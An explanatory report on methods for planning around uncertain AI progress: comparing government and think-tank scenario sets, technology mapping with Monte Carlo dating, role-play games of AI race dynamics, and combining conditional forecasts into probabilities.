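If three-quarters of the trainees found jobs they would not otherwise have found, the programme would cost £8,000 per job. If only one in ten did, each job would cost £60,000. These success rates are invented, but the scenarios give a clear reason to expect a large difference. In Transformation Economy, the government would do better to train people for care work or skilled trades and to set aside money for income support. It would also have to fund a bigger programme just as its tax revenue fell. A minister with only the AI capability forecast could not tell which of these economies to prepare for.

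This comparison does not isolate the effect of any one factor, because five scores change at once. AI reaches the same level of ability "by 2030" in Augmented Growth and "from 2029 onwards" in Transformation Economy, the harsher scenario, so workers and firms may have less time to adjust there. To find out how much cooperation matters by itself, a planner would have to change only the cooperation score and rewrite the story.

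Even across trajectories, more advanced AI does not always lead to more job losses. Open Frontier, in which AI progress slows, has a displacement score of 3, compared with 2 for Augmented Growth, where AI is more advanced. In Open Frontier, cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, let firms in the most exposed sectors replace staff despite the weaker technology. Planners who used AI capability as a proxy for unemployment would rank these two scenarios in the wrong order.

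The set lacks a scenario that combines very capable AI with limited use, because the two scenarios with continued progress and the one with accelerating progress all score 4 or 5 for adoption. The office accepts that this combination could occur, for instance if legal and organisational obstacles persist, and the slow spread of AI through American firms makes it worth considering. The 2023 set included a similar scenario, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but the office has since merged it into Take-Off.

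None of the axes covers general economic conditions. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, a fall in AI share prices in 2028 spreads to the wider economy, but no scenario combines a financial crash with faster AI progress. A pension fund worried about that combination would have to write its own scenario. The office also recommends testing plans against separate shocks, which it divides into policies that fail, trends that stop and unexpected events. A planning exercise could include a recession unrelated to AI as one of these shocks.

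The Department of Health and Social Care separated technology from the other factors more fully by assuming that advanced AI would exist. It chose the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios to examine how the health system would deploy, govern and benefit from AI. It reinterpreted some factors, expanding global cooperation to include whether Britain would build its AI systems or buy them. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry to check and refine the results. Assuming advanced AI gave the department more room to study these questions, but it left out both scenarios in which AI disappoints, which a hospital trust signing a ten-year contract also needs to consider.

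### No probabilities and no new British policies

The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its five scenarios. It argues that when nobody knows even the range of possible outcomes, more data and calculation cannot remove the uncertainty. The office also expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, or to move from one to another. The scenarios therefore cannot be assigned probabilities that add up to 100%, which would require exactly one of them to happen.

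Without probabilities, a department that can afford to guard against either Take-Off or Slow Burn, but not both, has to estimate for itself how likely each is. Its officials may give all five scenarios equal weight or worry most about the most vivid one.

The office makes some such judgments. It expects a few large companies to keep dominating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, through 2030. This implies Open Frontier, the scenario in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, is less likely than its equal place in the set suggests. Readers cannot tell whether the office would give this outcome a 30% or a 3% chance, and the difference would matter a great deal to a ministry choosing a supplier.

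The scenarios also contain no new British government policies, so that departments can use them to test their own. If Transformation Economy already included a large retraining scheme, departments could not use it to test the effect of such a scheme. The 2025 report followed the same rule. It also left out largely favourable futures, because most of the experts thought that policy would be needed to secure AI's benefits. The office added Augmented Growth in 2026 partly to give a more balanced picture.

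Excluding government action makes the scenarios less realistic. In 2025 the Government Office for Science itself called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. If unemployment reached the levels in Transformation Economy, the Treasury and the Bank of England would almost certainly respond. A planner should therefore use that scenario as a baseline for measuring the effect of a policy, not as a forecast of unemployment.

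The rule also hides how policies affect one another. The education ministry might test a retraining scheme while the Treasury tests a subsidy for firms that keep their staff. Each would assume the other had done nothing, so both could conclude that their own policy was essential. But a successful subsidy would leave fewer people to retrain, which the departments would discover only by testing the policies together.

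The rule is difficult to follow. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and the European Union have agreed on common safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, so the scenario already includes a British policy decision, and a department could not use it to find out whether Britain should join such an agreement.

### Two other sets of AI scenarios

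The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also used morphological analysis for *The future of AI*, but varied different factors. It presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. They range from Plateau, in which a shortage of good data and money stops large models from improving much, to an intelligence explosion.

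The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine, including automated AI research, protection against misuse, the size of the American lead over China, and an international safety agreement. Each has a yes-or-no outcome, which gives 512 combinations. The researchers compared pairs and triplets of outcomes, removed some combinations, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty experts from outside the AI industry then helped revise the stories.

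The Centre dropped most of the economic and resource factors when it cut its list to nine. It removed some as too far "upstream", meaning that they mattered mainly through their influence on the remaining factors. These included a global economic crisis, chip supply, a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, and public backlash. It removed job losses and rapid uptake as "downstream", because it expected them to follow largely from the abilities of AI systems and other factors on the list.

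That is a sensible way to keep the factors from overlapping when the subject is AI development, but it works less well for a planner concerned with employment or public finance. A recession would affect a finance ministry's budget directly, even if it had no effect on AI research. Job losses also deserve their own axis, because the British scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same AI capability but very different labour markets.

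Some of the discarded factors return in the stories. In Plateau, a trade war raises the cost of American data centres, and a recession becomes very likely. The Centre assumes that the computation used in the largest training runs initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in its fastest scenario, with growth slowing over time in both. It chose these rates to match the stories, so the scenarios do not show what would happen if computing power ran short while AI was otherwise advancing quickly.

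The Centre removed some combinations because they were of little use to policymakers, even if they were plausible, such as powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse. It also ruled out combining a developer's clear lead of at least a year with a narrow American lead over China, unless there was an international agreement. That makes sense if the leading developer is American. If the leader were Chinese, the United States would have no lead, and the yes-or-no question does not clearly cover that case. Like the British office, the Centre decided against giving likelihoods.

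The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, focused more on the technology. Its paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios for AI progress as a baseline for studying its effects. Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and each scenario has several variations. The paper describes AI's abilities with a set of indicators that the OECD is still developing. It considers uncertainty about the inputs to AI, but the scenarios differ in AI progress, not in unemployment or international relations.

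According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the paper contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An assessment of what AI systems could do wrong can naturally start from a range of possible abilities. The paper also includes a case without substantial progress by 2030, which the British office leaves out because even its slowest trajectory has substantial progress by then.

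| Factor | Government Office for Science | Centre for Future Generations | Hobbs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | Slows, continues or accelerates | Gradual or fast | Stalls, slows, continues or accelerates |
| Control of advanced AI | Varies | Varies | No separate axis |
| International relations | Varies | Varies | No separate axis |
| Adoption and job losses | Vary separately | Follow largely from other factors | Left to later analysis of impacts |
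| Computing power and data | Part of the capability uncertainty | Part of the stories | Uncertain inputs to AI progress |

An employment ministry could take the OECD's four courses of progress and add the missing factors itself. If it allowed two outcomes each for adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation, it would have 32 combinations (4 × 2 × 2 × 2), the same number the British team started with in 2023. Like that team, it would then have to decide which combinations were believable and which few were worth writing up.

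## How does a technology map feed into strategic planning?

A technology map gives planners a range of dates for each technology, and they write scenarios about the economic and political conditions in which it might arrive. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) sets out a procedure for this. Forecasters use judgmental distillation mapping (JDM) to condense data and expert opinion into a map. Planners build scenarios around the map and can try them out in a role-playing game. The forecasters then use what they have learned to choose better questions for the next map, perhaps a year later.

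The framework concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that could dramatically change social structures or people's quality of life. Gruetzemacher considers it undesirable to forecast such AI with only a date. Nobody knows what form it will take. It might be one general system or a large collection of specialised services, and a map can show both possibilities.

*Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) describes a 2009 workshop at which 13 researchers tried to agree on a step-by-step path to human-level AI (HLAI). The participants tended to favour paths that matched their own research, and they agreed on very little. They produced seven milestones on a grid, from learning to play video games to passing a test of general employability, but no path connecting them. In JDM, the forecaster draws the map after questioning the experts, so they do not all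 have to agree in one meeting.

### How JDM produces a map

The forecaster starts with three kinds of input:

- Historical data and statistical forecasts, including trends in computing power and the results of "tech mining", in which software searches patents and other documents for signs of where research is heading.
- Expert judgments from surveys and interviews and, if there is enough money, from Delphi panels, prediction markets or people with excellent forecasting records.
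- Scenarios, which at this stage may be as small as a description of one future technology and what it would make possible.

These inputs contain far more than any expert could read, so the forecaster gives each expert a manageable part. An expert might see a graph that extends a past trend and judge whether the extension is reasonable. If she disagrees with it, the forecaster asks what trend she would expect, what economic limits apply, and how she would answer another expert's objection. Over several rounds of questionnaires and interviews, the forecaster reduces the material to a map of, typically, six to twenty technologies.

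The technologies at the start of the map are near enough for experts to forecast directly. Gruetzemacher calls the others second-order or higher-order technologies, because they depend on earlier ones. He argues that the usual methods can't date these directly, and that even the best forecasters of political events do no better than chance more than five years ahead. In JDM, experts therefore provide the links between technologies and the dates of the nearer ones. A Monte Carlo simulation then estimates the remaining dates by drawing dates at random from the experts' distributions thousands of times and counting the results.

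The forecaster has a lot of influence over the map because she decides which evidence each expert sees, how to combine conflicting answers, and which technologies to leave out. Two teams could produce different maps from the same inputs, and the only way to find out how different would be to have both teams make one.

### A worked example

Suppose a map begins with two technologies, an AI system that can remember months of work and another that can reliably check its own results. Experts think that each is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2027 to 2031 and that the two arrival dates are independent. An automated analyst needs both, and combining them takes no extra time.

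In one run, the computer might draw 2028 for the memory system and 2031 for the checking system. The analyst then arrives in 2031, because it has to wait for the later of the two. After many runs, the results approach these probabilities:

| By the end of | Memory system | Checking system | Analyst, if it needs both | Analyst, if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% | 4% | 36% |
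| 2028 | 40% | 40% | 16% | 64% |
| 2029 | 60% | 60% | 36% | 84% |
| 2030 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 96% |
| 2031 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each of the two systems has a 60% chance of having arrived by 2029. That is the first year by which the chance passes 50%, so it is the median date for each. But the chance that both have arrived by then is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the analyst's median date for having both is 2030. If combining them took either one year or three, with equal chances, the median would move to 2032.

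The last column shows how much the analyst's median date depends on its link to the two systems. With the experts' dates unchanged, the median would be 2028 if either system alone were enough to build the analyst, two years earlier than if it needs both. The experts might also be wrong that the two dates are independent. If the same breakthrough would deliver both systems at once, the median would be 2029.

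The level of detail in the map can also change the forecast. If the forecaster divides the analyst's requirements into five technologies with the same dates as before, the chance that all five arrive by 2030 is 33%, and the median moves to 2031. The later date may reflect how hard the analyst really is to build. But a forecaster who keeps adding requirements without looking for ways around them will produce dates that are too late.

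Gruetzemacher gives the links in his example different strengths and puts the calculation in an online notebook. He assigned the dates at random to show what a finished map might look like, so they are not a forecast.

### From the map to scenarios

Gruetzemacher says the technology map's weakness is its "heavy focus on the technology". He suggests two ways to add economic, political, social and resource factors. Planners would write three or four scenarios using the intuitive logics method for high-level decisions and public use, and they would draw a much larger network of linked scenarios for detailed work.

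A hypothetical port authority must decide whether to sign a 25-year contract to automate its container terminals. A technology map gives a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2031 and 90% by 2037 that AI will be able to run the cranes and vehicles without human operators. The port's planners write three scenarios: dockworkers strike against the contract, tariffs cut the number of containers by a third, and insurers refuse to cover a terminal with no staff. Gruetzemacher expects such scenarios to suit politicians and others with no training in forecasting.

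He doesn't explain which of the map's dates should go into each scenario. If the planners use only the median, they lose the information about early and late arrival that JDM was designed to provide. They could instead run nine tests of the contract, with the technology arriving in 2028, 2031 and 2037 in each of the three scenarios. Suppose the contract loses money only when trade falls and the technology arrives in 2037. The port could then ask for the right to cancel if the cranes still need operators in 2033.

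For detailed planning, Gruetzemacher recommends scenario network mapping. Its workshops typically involve about 20 people, who think of several hundred possible scenarios, keep 30 to 50 and draw arrows from causes to effects. Traditional methods produce two to eight scenarios, according to Gruetzemacher and Paradice. Each scenario in a network is much smaller than a traditional one, and a possible future is a path through several of them. When something changes, planners can add, remove or move a scenario without starting again.

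The method relies on the holonic principle, which treats every scenario as a whole made up of smaller scenarios and as part of a larger one. "Dockworkers accept automation" might be one scenario in the port's network, and part of a larger one in which ports across the region automate. The planners could divide it into smaller scenarios in which the union wins a guarantee of no compulsory redundancies, the government pays for early retirement, and a trial terminal runs for a year without a serious accident. The port can then see what it could do to make acceptance more likely. Gruetzemacher notes that these networks may contain information too sensitive to publish. The port, for example, may not want the union to read its network.

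The two kinds of map are hard to combine because JDM attaches probabilities to dates, while scenario network mapping produces no probabilities. The port would have a probability that the software is ready by 2031, but only an arrow showing that a strike might delay the terminal. Gruetzemacher says that planners would have to modify the standard workshop to include the technology map, but he does not describe the changes. He also mentions, as a possible extension, a separate JDM process for economic and political events that keeps the technology map fixed.

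### Do the planners need AI experts?

Gruetzemacher claims that this half of the framework requires no AI experts. It does require other experts, who for the port would include people who know about shipping, labour relations and insurance. The map already summarizes the AI experts' opinions, and a machine-learning researcher has no special knowledge of how a dockworkers' union will vote. Leaving AI researchers out also saves money and prevents them from arguing in the planning workshop about whose research matters most.

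The claim is sound for much of the work, but planners still need help understanding the map. If all they have is a date for "AI that can operate cranes", a port's planners won't know how often the system will make mistakes, what it will cost to run, or whether it will work in fog. If they guess, each may imagine a different machine, and their scenarios will disagree for reasons unrelated to ports.

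Planners also need help when a scenario would affect the technology. Suppose a scenario has a trade war cutting off advanced chips. Somebody has to judge whether that would delay the crane software by six months or five years, or whether existing chips are good enough. An economist can estimate the effect on chip prices, but estimating the effect on AI research also takes technical knowledge.

The British government brought technical knowledge into its scenario work. A sensible compromise would be to have an AI expert explain the map before the workshops and review the draft scenarios afterwards, and to leave the rest to the planners.

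### Trying out the scenarios in a game

Gruetzemacher includes a role-playing game in the framework to train decision-makers and to refine the scenarios. The players, rather than the scenario's author, decide how everybody behaves, so they may do something the author never considered.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a role-playing game after two years of development and more than 30 events, with between three and 70 participants. The first games had almost no rules. Players chose roles such as the president of China or the head of a company, and took whatever actions they thought realistic. The facilitator decided what happened next, sometimes using a random number generator. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income that kept most people content, and reports that somebody had built AGI.

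Avin and colleagues argue that role-play suits problems where the outcome depends on several actors in conflict, their choices are poorly understood and the changes could be large. In research they cite on forecasting conflicts, experts and novices did badly when asked to put themselves in another person's position, but groups who acted out the roles together predicted the real decisions much more accurately. This supports using role-play to predict how people will behave in a dispute, but it is weaker evidence for a game that simulates more than a decade and involves technology that does not yet exist.

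The later version, called *Intelligence Rising*, has more rules. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, the teams negotiate, choose up to two policy actions and decide which AI research to fund. They commit to their choices before learning what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the choices at once, using dice for some results. Teams can keep their research secret.

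The players advance through a prewritten "technology tree". It shows which technologies depend on others, as a JDM map does, but it sets no dates. A technology arrives when a team has invested enough and rolled well, so a blockade or a treaty can speed up or delay it. The port planners in the earlier example could not influence the technology's timing, because they took its dates from the map. Avin and colleagues also chose a fairly fast pace of progress, partly because they could not run a realistic game set in the politics of 2050 or 2100. They tell players about this bias after every game.

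### What 43 games found

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 simulation games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. In most games, the companies moved faster than governments could respond. American and Chinese companies generally sided with their own governments. Teams spied on each other and broke promises, and the runner-up in the race sometimes attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI. Good outcomes almost always required the competitors to cooperate.

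Several of these patterns owe something to the rules or to the facilitators' decisions:

| What often happened | How the game contributed |
|---|---|
| Governments reacted too late | The designers made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early |
| Losing access to chips slowed AI but did not stop it | The facilitator decided how much research capacity a blockade would cost |
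| The United States found it harder than China to nationalise AI companies | The American team had to pass extra tests representing Congress or the courts |
| American policy changed after elections | A dice roll every two turns could replace the president |

These rules may well be realistic, but seeing the same pattern in game after game can't confirm an assumption that was built in from the start. Such assumptions can be very specific. For example, the effect of losing chips depended on when a new chip factory in Arizona would be working. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had assumed 2026 or 2027, but when they wrote the paper they expected 2028, so a real disruption could be worse than the one in their games.

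The evidence also comes mainly from people who ran the game or already knew about AI. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. They completed a standard report for only 17 of the 43 games and drew the lessons partly from memory, although a co-author who had not run any games led that work. Most players already knew more about AI than the general public, and at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

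No team ever delayed the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This result is harder to attribute to ignorance, since many players knew about the dangers. The rules still encouraged them to gamble, because each team had victory conditions and a simulated catastrophe harms no one. A planner could reasonably conclude that knowing about a danger may not stop competitors, and should plan for a rival that understands the risk and goes ahead anyway.

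The games are more useful for showing how an event could begin and what other countries might do next than for estimating its probability. In about a third of the more recent games, computing power was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and China's military seized the island's main chip factories. That does not mean the chance of an invasion is 33%. Schwabe (1994) makes the general point in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, a RAND paper, that gaming increases understanding but does not solve the problem.

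### Connecting games with forecasts

A planner who wants a probability has to combine the game with forecasting. RAND published a paper on this in 2026. Society Speaks' discussion page about the paper, *Integrating Forecasting with Gaming* (2026), describes the aim as better decisions, learning and strategic assessment in American defence organisations. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) advises intelligence analysts to use forecasting to supplement scenario planning and other established methods, not to replace them.

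Games and forecasts can inform each other. Suppose players in the port's game discover that a rival port could hire away all the engineers who maintain the automated cranes. The port can ask forecasters how likely the rival is to expand within two years. If the forecasters say 2%, the planners might note the danger and move on, but at 40% they would want to write the engineers' contracts before the main contract. Forecasters could also choose the opening conditions of the next game, so that players spend their time on reasonably likely dangers.

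Gruetzemacher suggested something similar in 2019: analysts build a model, run a game to see where people depart from it, and then revise the model. War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and strategy, recommends that designers decide before a game how it will connect with other research. For example, an office might use a game to find promising technologies for a tactical problem and then model the best ones in more detail.

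### Cost and evidence

Gruetzemacher admits that JDM is expensive because it needs many experts and a team of skilled forecasters. He suggests keeping costs down by giving most of the work to early-career people and using experienced forecasters as advisers. The planning half adds more work. Four half-day workshops with 20 people, a format he cites for scenario network mapping, take up 40 working days of participants' time, not counting preparing the material and writing up the results.

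The choice of experts also matters. A company that consults only its own staff may turn its existing beliefs into a map. Gruetzemacher considers deliberately favouring researchers at the organisations doing the most relevant work, because they may know things that others do not, but their careers and shares may also depend on rapid progress. Whether a company favours informed experts or disinterested ones could move the dates on the map by years.

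An annual cycle needs an institution that will keep funding it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has now closed, collected forecasts on politics, technology and policy from several thousand people and used them to inform RAND's research. It followed earlier programmes at Georgetown University and the University of Maryland.

The 2019 paper proposed JDM without testing it. Gruetzemacher suggested a pilot that would include some questions that could be answered in one to three years, so that forecasters could check their accuracy before spending more. But such a pilot would mainly test the dates of the nearest technologies. In the worked example, the memory and checking systems could both arrive when the experts expected, and the automated analyst could still be ten years away because it needed something missing from the map. To test the links between technologies, forecasters would have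 to wait for the later ones or try the method on a field that moves faster.

These problems remained open a year later. In the 2020 Delphi on research priorities by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, experts placed two questions among the most important for the field: how to validate forecasts whose outcomes are not yet known, and how to make forecasts useful for decisions. The experts also seemed to find statistical methods more promising than judgmental ones. They thought judgment could usefully supplement statistical methods, whereas JDM gives judgment the larger role.

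In his doctoral dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2020) tried out parts of the framework. He claims it is the first known study to demonstrate a holistic forecasting framework in any field. According to the abstract, the work included a survey, interviews, an analysis of research publications and a Delphi study, and produced forecasts from two of the techniques. The abstract does not mention strategic scenarios or a role-playing game. The game has had by far the longest trial, but Avin and colleagues do not describe taking its technology tree from a JDM map. It is therefore unclear whether anyone has used a JDM map to develop scenarios and a game that then informed a real decision.

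## How can economic and political events be forecast separately while the technology map stays fixed?

Forecasters can estimate the probability of an economic or political event several times, each time assuming a different course of AI progress. They then average the estimates, giving more weight to the courses that the technology map shows as more likely. The idea comes from one sentence in Gruetzemacher's 2019 paper, which mentions forecasting economic and political events in "a separate JDM process keeping the technology map fixed". He does not say which events to choose, who should forecast them, how their questions should refer to the map, or how to combine the estimates.

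Keeping the map fixed means that nobody changes it while others are forecasting against it. The rule is a convenience, and politics can still affect AI. For example, a national limit on data centres could slow AI research.

### From the map to a probability

Suppose an energy ministry wants to know whether parliament will limit new grid connections for data centres in 2029 or 2030. It could fill in Gruetzemacher's missing details like this:

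1. The ministry freezes one version of the technology map and dates it, so that everyone works from the same version.
2. It reduces the map to a few capability trajectories. A map of 12 technologies with five possible arrival years each allows about 244 million combinations, and nobody can answer questions about all of them. The ministry might instead sort the runs of the map's simulation by the longest software project that AI can reliably finish without help at the end of 2028. Runs below a month count as slow progress, runs between a month and a year as continued progress, and anything longer as accelerating progress.
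3. It recruits economists, political analysts and trained forecasters, and gives them a short description of each trajectory.
4. These people estimate the chance of a limit once for each trajectory. They can do this in Delphi rounds.
5. The ministry multiplies each answer by the trajectory's weight, which is the share of simulation runs that fell into it, and adds the results.
6. When the technology forecasters revise the map, the ministry replaces the weights.

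If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the trajectories and E is the event, the calculation in the fifth step is

P(E) = P(T₁) × P(E given T₁) + P(T₂) × P(E given T₂) + P(T₃) × P(E given T₃)

The formula works only if exactly one of the trajectories will happen. Sorting simulation runs into trajectory groups guarantees this, because every run falls into exactly one group. The British government's five scenarios would not meet this condition, because they can overlap.

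Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 runs show slow progress, 4,500 continued progress and 1,500 accelerating progress. The forecasters think that faster progress would raise demand for electricity and make a limit more likely. Some months later, the technology forecasters revise the map and the weights change:

| Trajectory | Chance of a limit | Original weight | Contribution | Revised weight | Contribution |
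|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 0.40 | 4.00% | 0.20 | 2.0% |
| Continued | 25% | 0.45 | 11.25% | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| Accelerating | 50% | 0.15 | 7.50% | 0.30 | 15.0% |
| Total | | 1.00 | 22.75% | 1.00 | 29.5% |

The chance of a limit rises from about 23% to 29.5%, without the ministry having to ask the economists and political analysts anything new.

### Reusing answers and dividing the work

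Reusing the event forecasts saves a lot of work when there are many events. If 20 people forecast 30 events on three trajectories, they give 1,800 answers. At ten minutes each, that takes 300 hours, whereas changing the weights on the trajectories takes minutes. Technology forecasts also change often enough to make this saving useful. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between two expert surveys a year apart. Economists who had built the first survey's date into all their forecasts would have had to redo them.

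The answers do go out of date for other reasons. If an election brings in a government that has promised to protect household electricity supplies, all three conditional probabilities should change, even if the technology map stays the same. The ministry also has to ask the questions again if it redraws the boundaries between trajectories.

Dividing the work lets people forecast what they know about. A specialist in energy politics can estimate how parliament would react to rapid AI progress without knowing whether it will happen. Separate answers also show where two advisers disagree. If one gives a limit a 23% chance overall and the other gives it 29.5%, they may agree completely about politics and differ only about technology. A third adviser who gives the limit a 23% chance on every trajectory has the same total as the first, but thinks AI progress makes no difference to the limit's chances.

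The people answering must still be good at forecasting, and knowing a subject does not guarantee that. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes a study Tetlock published in 2005, in which experienced political experts struggled to predict world events better than random guessing. Events they were 100% certain would happen did so 80% of the time. Tetlock later recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, trained them to think in probabilities and put them in teams. His best performers scored 30% better than career CIA analysts with access to classified information. They divided hard questions into parts, looked up how often similar events had happened, adjusted for what was different this time, and kept revising their forecasts.

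That is a good reason to pair subject experts with trained forecasters, though Tetlock is describing his own project. But even the best forecasters do little better than guessing at events three to five years ahead. The ministry's question about 2029 and 2030 falls in that range, so the figures of 10%, 25% and 50% deserve less trust than an estimate for next year.

### Events that share a cause

Planners often need to know the chance that two bad outcomes will occur together. Suppose the ministry also asks for the chance that unemployment will exceed 8%, and the estimates are 5% with slow progress, 10% with continued progress and 40% with accelerating progress. Using the original weights, the overall chance of high unemployment is 12.5%.

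Multiplying the two totals, 22.75% and 12.5%, gives a 2.8% chance of both a limit and high unemployment. That is too low, because rapid AI progress makes both more likely. The ministry should multiply within each trajectory and only then apply the weights:

(0.40 × 10% × 5%) + (0.45 × 25% × 10%) + (0.15 × 50% × 40%) = 4.3%

The chance of both events is 4.3%, about one and a half times what multiplying their totals gives. About 70% of that chance comes from the accelerating trajectory, which has a weight of only 0.15. The 4.3% figure still assumes that the two events don't affect each other once the trajectory is known. If unemployed people blame data centres and demand a limit, the figure should be higher, and the ministry would need the cross-impact questions that scenario planners use. A second JDM process would be useful here, because the forecasters could map the events and the links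 between them and run the simulation separately for each trajectory.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Since forecasters do better over short periods, a team can look for events in the next year or two that would change its view of the distant one. Forecasters call such an event a crux. *CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models think of useful cruxes, judges them by their value of information, which depends on how far the answer shifts beliefs about the final outcome. *CruxBench* (2026) uses the same total-probability formula as the fixed-map procedure. If q is the chance that the answer to the crux is yes, p₁ the chance of the final outcome after a yes, and p₀ its chance after a no, the chance before anyone knows the answer is

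p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

A simple measure of a question's value is how far p will move on average when the answer arrives. That works out as 2 × q × (1 − q) × the difference between p₁ and p₀. Take the 25% chance of a limit on the continued trajectory and three invented cruxes:

| Question about the next year | Chance of yes | Chance of a limit after yes | Chance of a limit after no | Average move |
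|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will household electricity prices rise by more than 15%? | 40% | 40% | 15% | 12 points |
| Will the opposition choose a new leader? | 50% | 26% | 24% | 1 point |
| Will a data centre cause a blackout in the capital? | 2% | 74% | 24% | 2 points |

A blackout would matter far more than a rise in prices, but it is so unlikely that the ministry would learn little on average by asking about it. The leadership question is as uncertain as possible, but neither answer would matter much. A useful crux has to be both uncertain and important. Planners who use intuitive logics choose critical uncertainties by the same two criteria, and the formula quantifies that choice.

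These values are harder to check afterwards, because a forecasting platform records only how the probability changed after the outcome that occurred. If prices rise and the probability of a limit goes from 25% to 40%, the record doesn't show what it would have been if prices had not risen. An analyst who knows that forecasters had given a price rise a 40% chance can use the formula to calculate that this second probability should have been 15%, provided that their estimates were consistent.

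The Forecasting Research Institute combines several such questions in a conditional tree. Each branch is a possible answer to one question, and later forecasts assume the answers before them. In the ministry's tree, a 15% rise in prices might lead to the question of whether the governing party loses the next local elections. If forecasters put the chance of a loss at 50%, and the chance of a limit at 55% after a loss and 25% after a win, the average is the 40% in the table.

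The fixed-map procedure is a conditional tree that branches first on the course of AI progress. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 paths for one AI trajectory and 3,072 for three, so the ministry would have to include only the questions whose answers make a large difference.

### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

In 2026 RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus published a method for moving from scenarios to questions of this kind and back again. They call it Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF). Project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results work through five steps:

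1. They agree on the topic, the aims, the period to cover and who has a stake in the outcome.
2. They write scenarios in the usual way and break them down into drivers, smaller drivers and signals, which are observable signs that a driver is changing. They then turn the signals into questions that will have a definite answer, and keep the ones with a high value of information.
3. They arrange the questions in a forecasting map that shows which signal and driver each belongs to.
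4. They feed the forecasters' probabilities and reasons back into the scenarios as these change. If a question has a surprising answer, or one that contradicts a key assumption, they look again at the scenario and how they divided it up.
5. They brief policymakers on the revised scenarios in time for the organisation's regular planning, and then repeat the process.

The energy ministry might begin with a scenario in which voters turn against data centres. One driver would be household bills, a smaller driver within it would be the charge for using the grid, and a signal would be a decision by the energy regulator. The forecasters could estimate the probability that the regulator will approve an increase of more than 10% in household grid charges by 30 June 2027. If their estimate rose from 20% to 60%, the ministry would give the scenario more attention, without having to decide how likely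 the whole scenario was.

RAND illustrates the same kind of breakdown with a decision about how to position NATO forces in Poland. The officials' larger question is whether Russia will invade Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania by 2027. One of the smaller questions is how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after the fighting in Ukraine ends. Forecasters answer with probabilities and reasons, and analysts score their accuracy, check for bias and combine the answers. Analysts can also ask the forecasters again when circumstances change.

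ISF fills in much of what Gruetzemacher left out about economic and political events, especially how to find good questions. But it does not include a fixed technology map, so AI progress would be one driver among many. A planner could combine the two methods by asking the ISF questions once per trajectory. With three trajectories, forty questions would become 120, but the planner could ask a question only once if AI progress should not affect the answer, such as whether a minister will resign this month.

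There is little public evidence so far of how well ISF works. Mint's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, an article from *The Economist*, describes ISF as an AI forecasting system that RAND completed in February 2026. ISF estimated a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026, higher than many experts would have said. No human checked its inputs or outputs, although government agencies normally require that, so we can learn little from the result about a process in which experts and forecasters work together. A single forecast could not show how well ISF works anyway, because the regime's survival would be consistent with either a 20% or a 2% chance of collapse or replacement.

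Mint also quotes Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the United Nations Development Programme. His team finds only three public conflict models useful, and only where there is already fighting. He considers all of them unreliable at predicting new conflicts. Many of the events that matter to AI planners are also new, such as a country's first limit on data centres, so models that forecast the course of existing disputes well may not forecast these events well.

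### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Many scenario planners would object to much of this arithmetic. They argue that there are so many possible futures that people can judge only whether each is plausible, not how probable it is. Chermack and colleagues consider scenario planning critical in times of "radical uncertainty", which for them includes technological disruption as well as war and climate risk. Forecasters have no past cases from which to estimate how often parliaments limit data centres once AI can do a year's work by itself. These planners would call a figure of 22.75% falsely precise, because it rests on three opinions about politics and three weights that are also partly opinion.

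Some forecasts do look falsely precise. In April 2026 the International Organisation for Migration, a UN body, predicted that drought, floods and fighting would drive 304,362 people in Somalia from their homes within three months. The last few digits can't mean anything. Yet about three weeks later one of its data scientists thought the forecast might be only a few per cent off. If so, "about 300,000" would have been very useful to an aid agency, and the false precision was a reason to round the number rather than withhold it.

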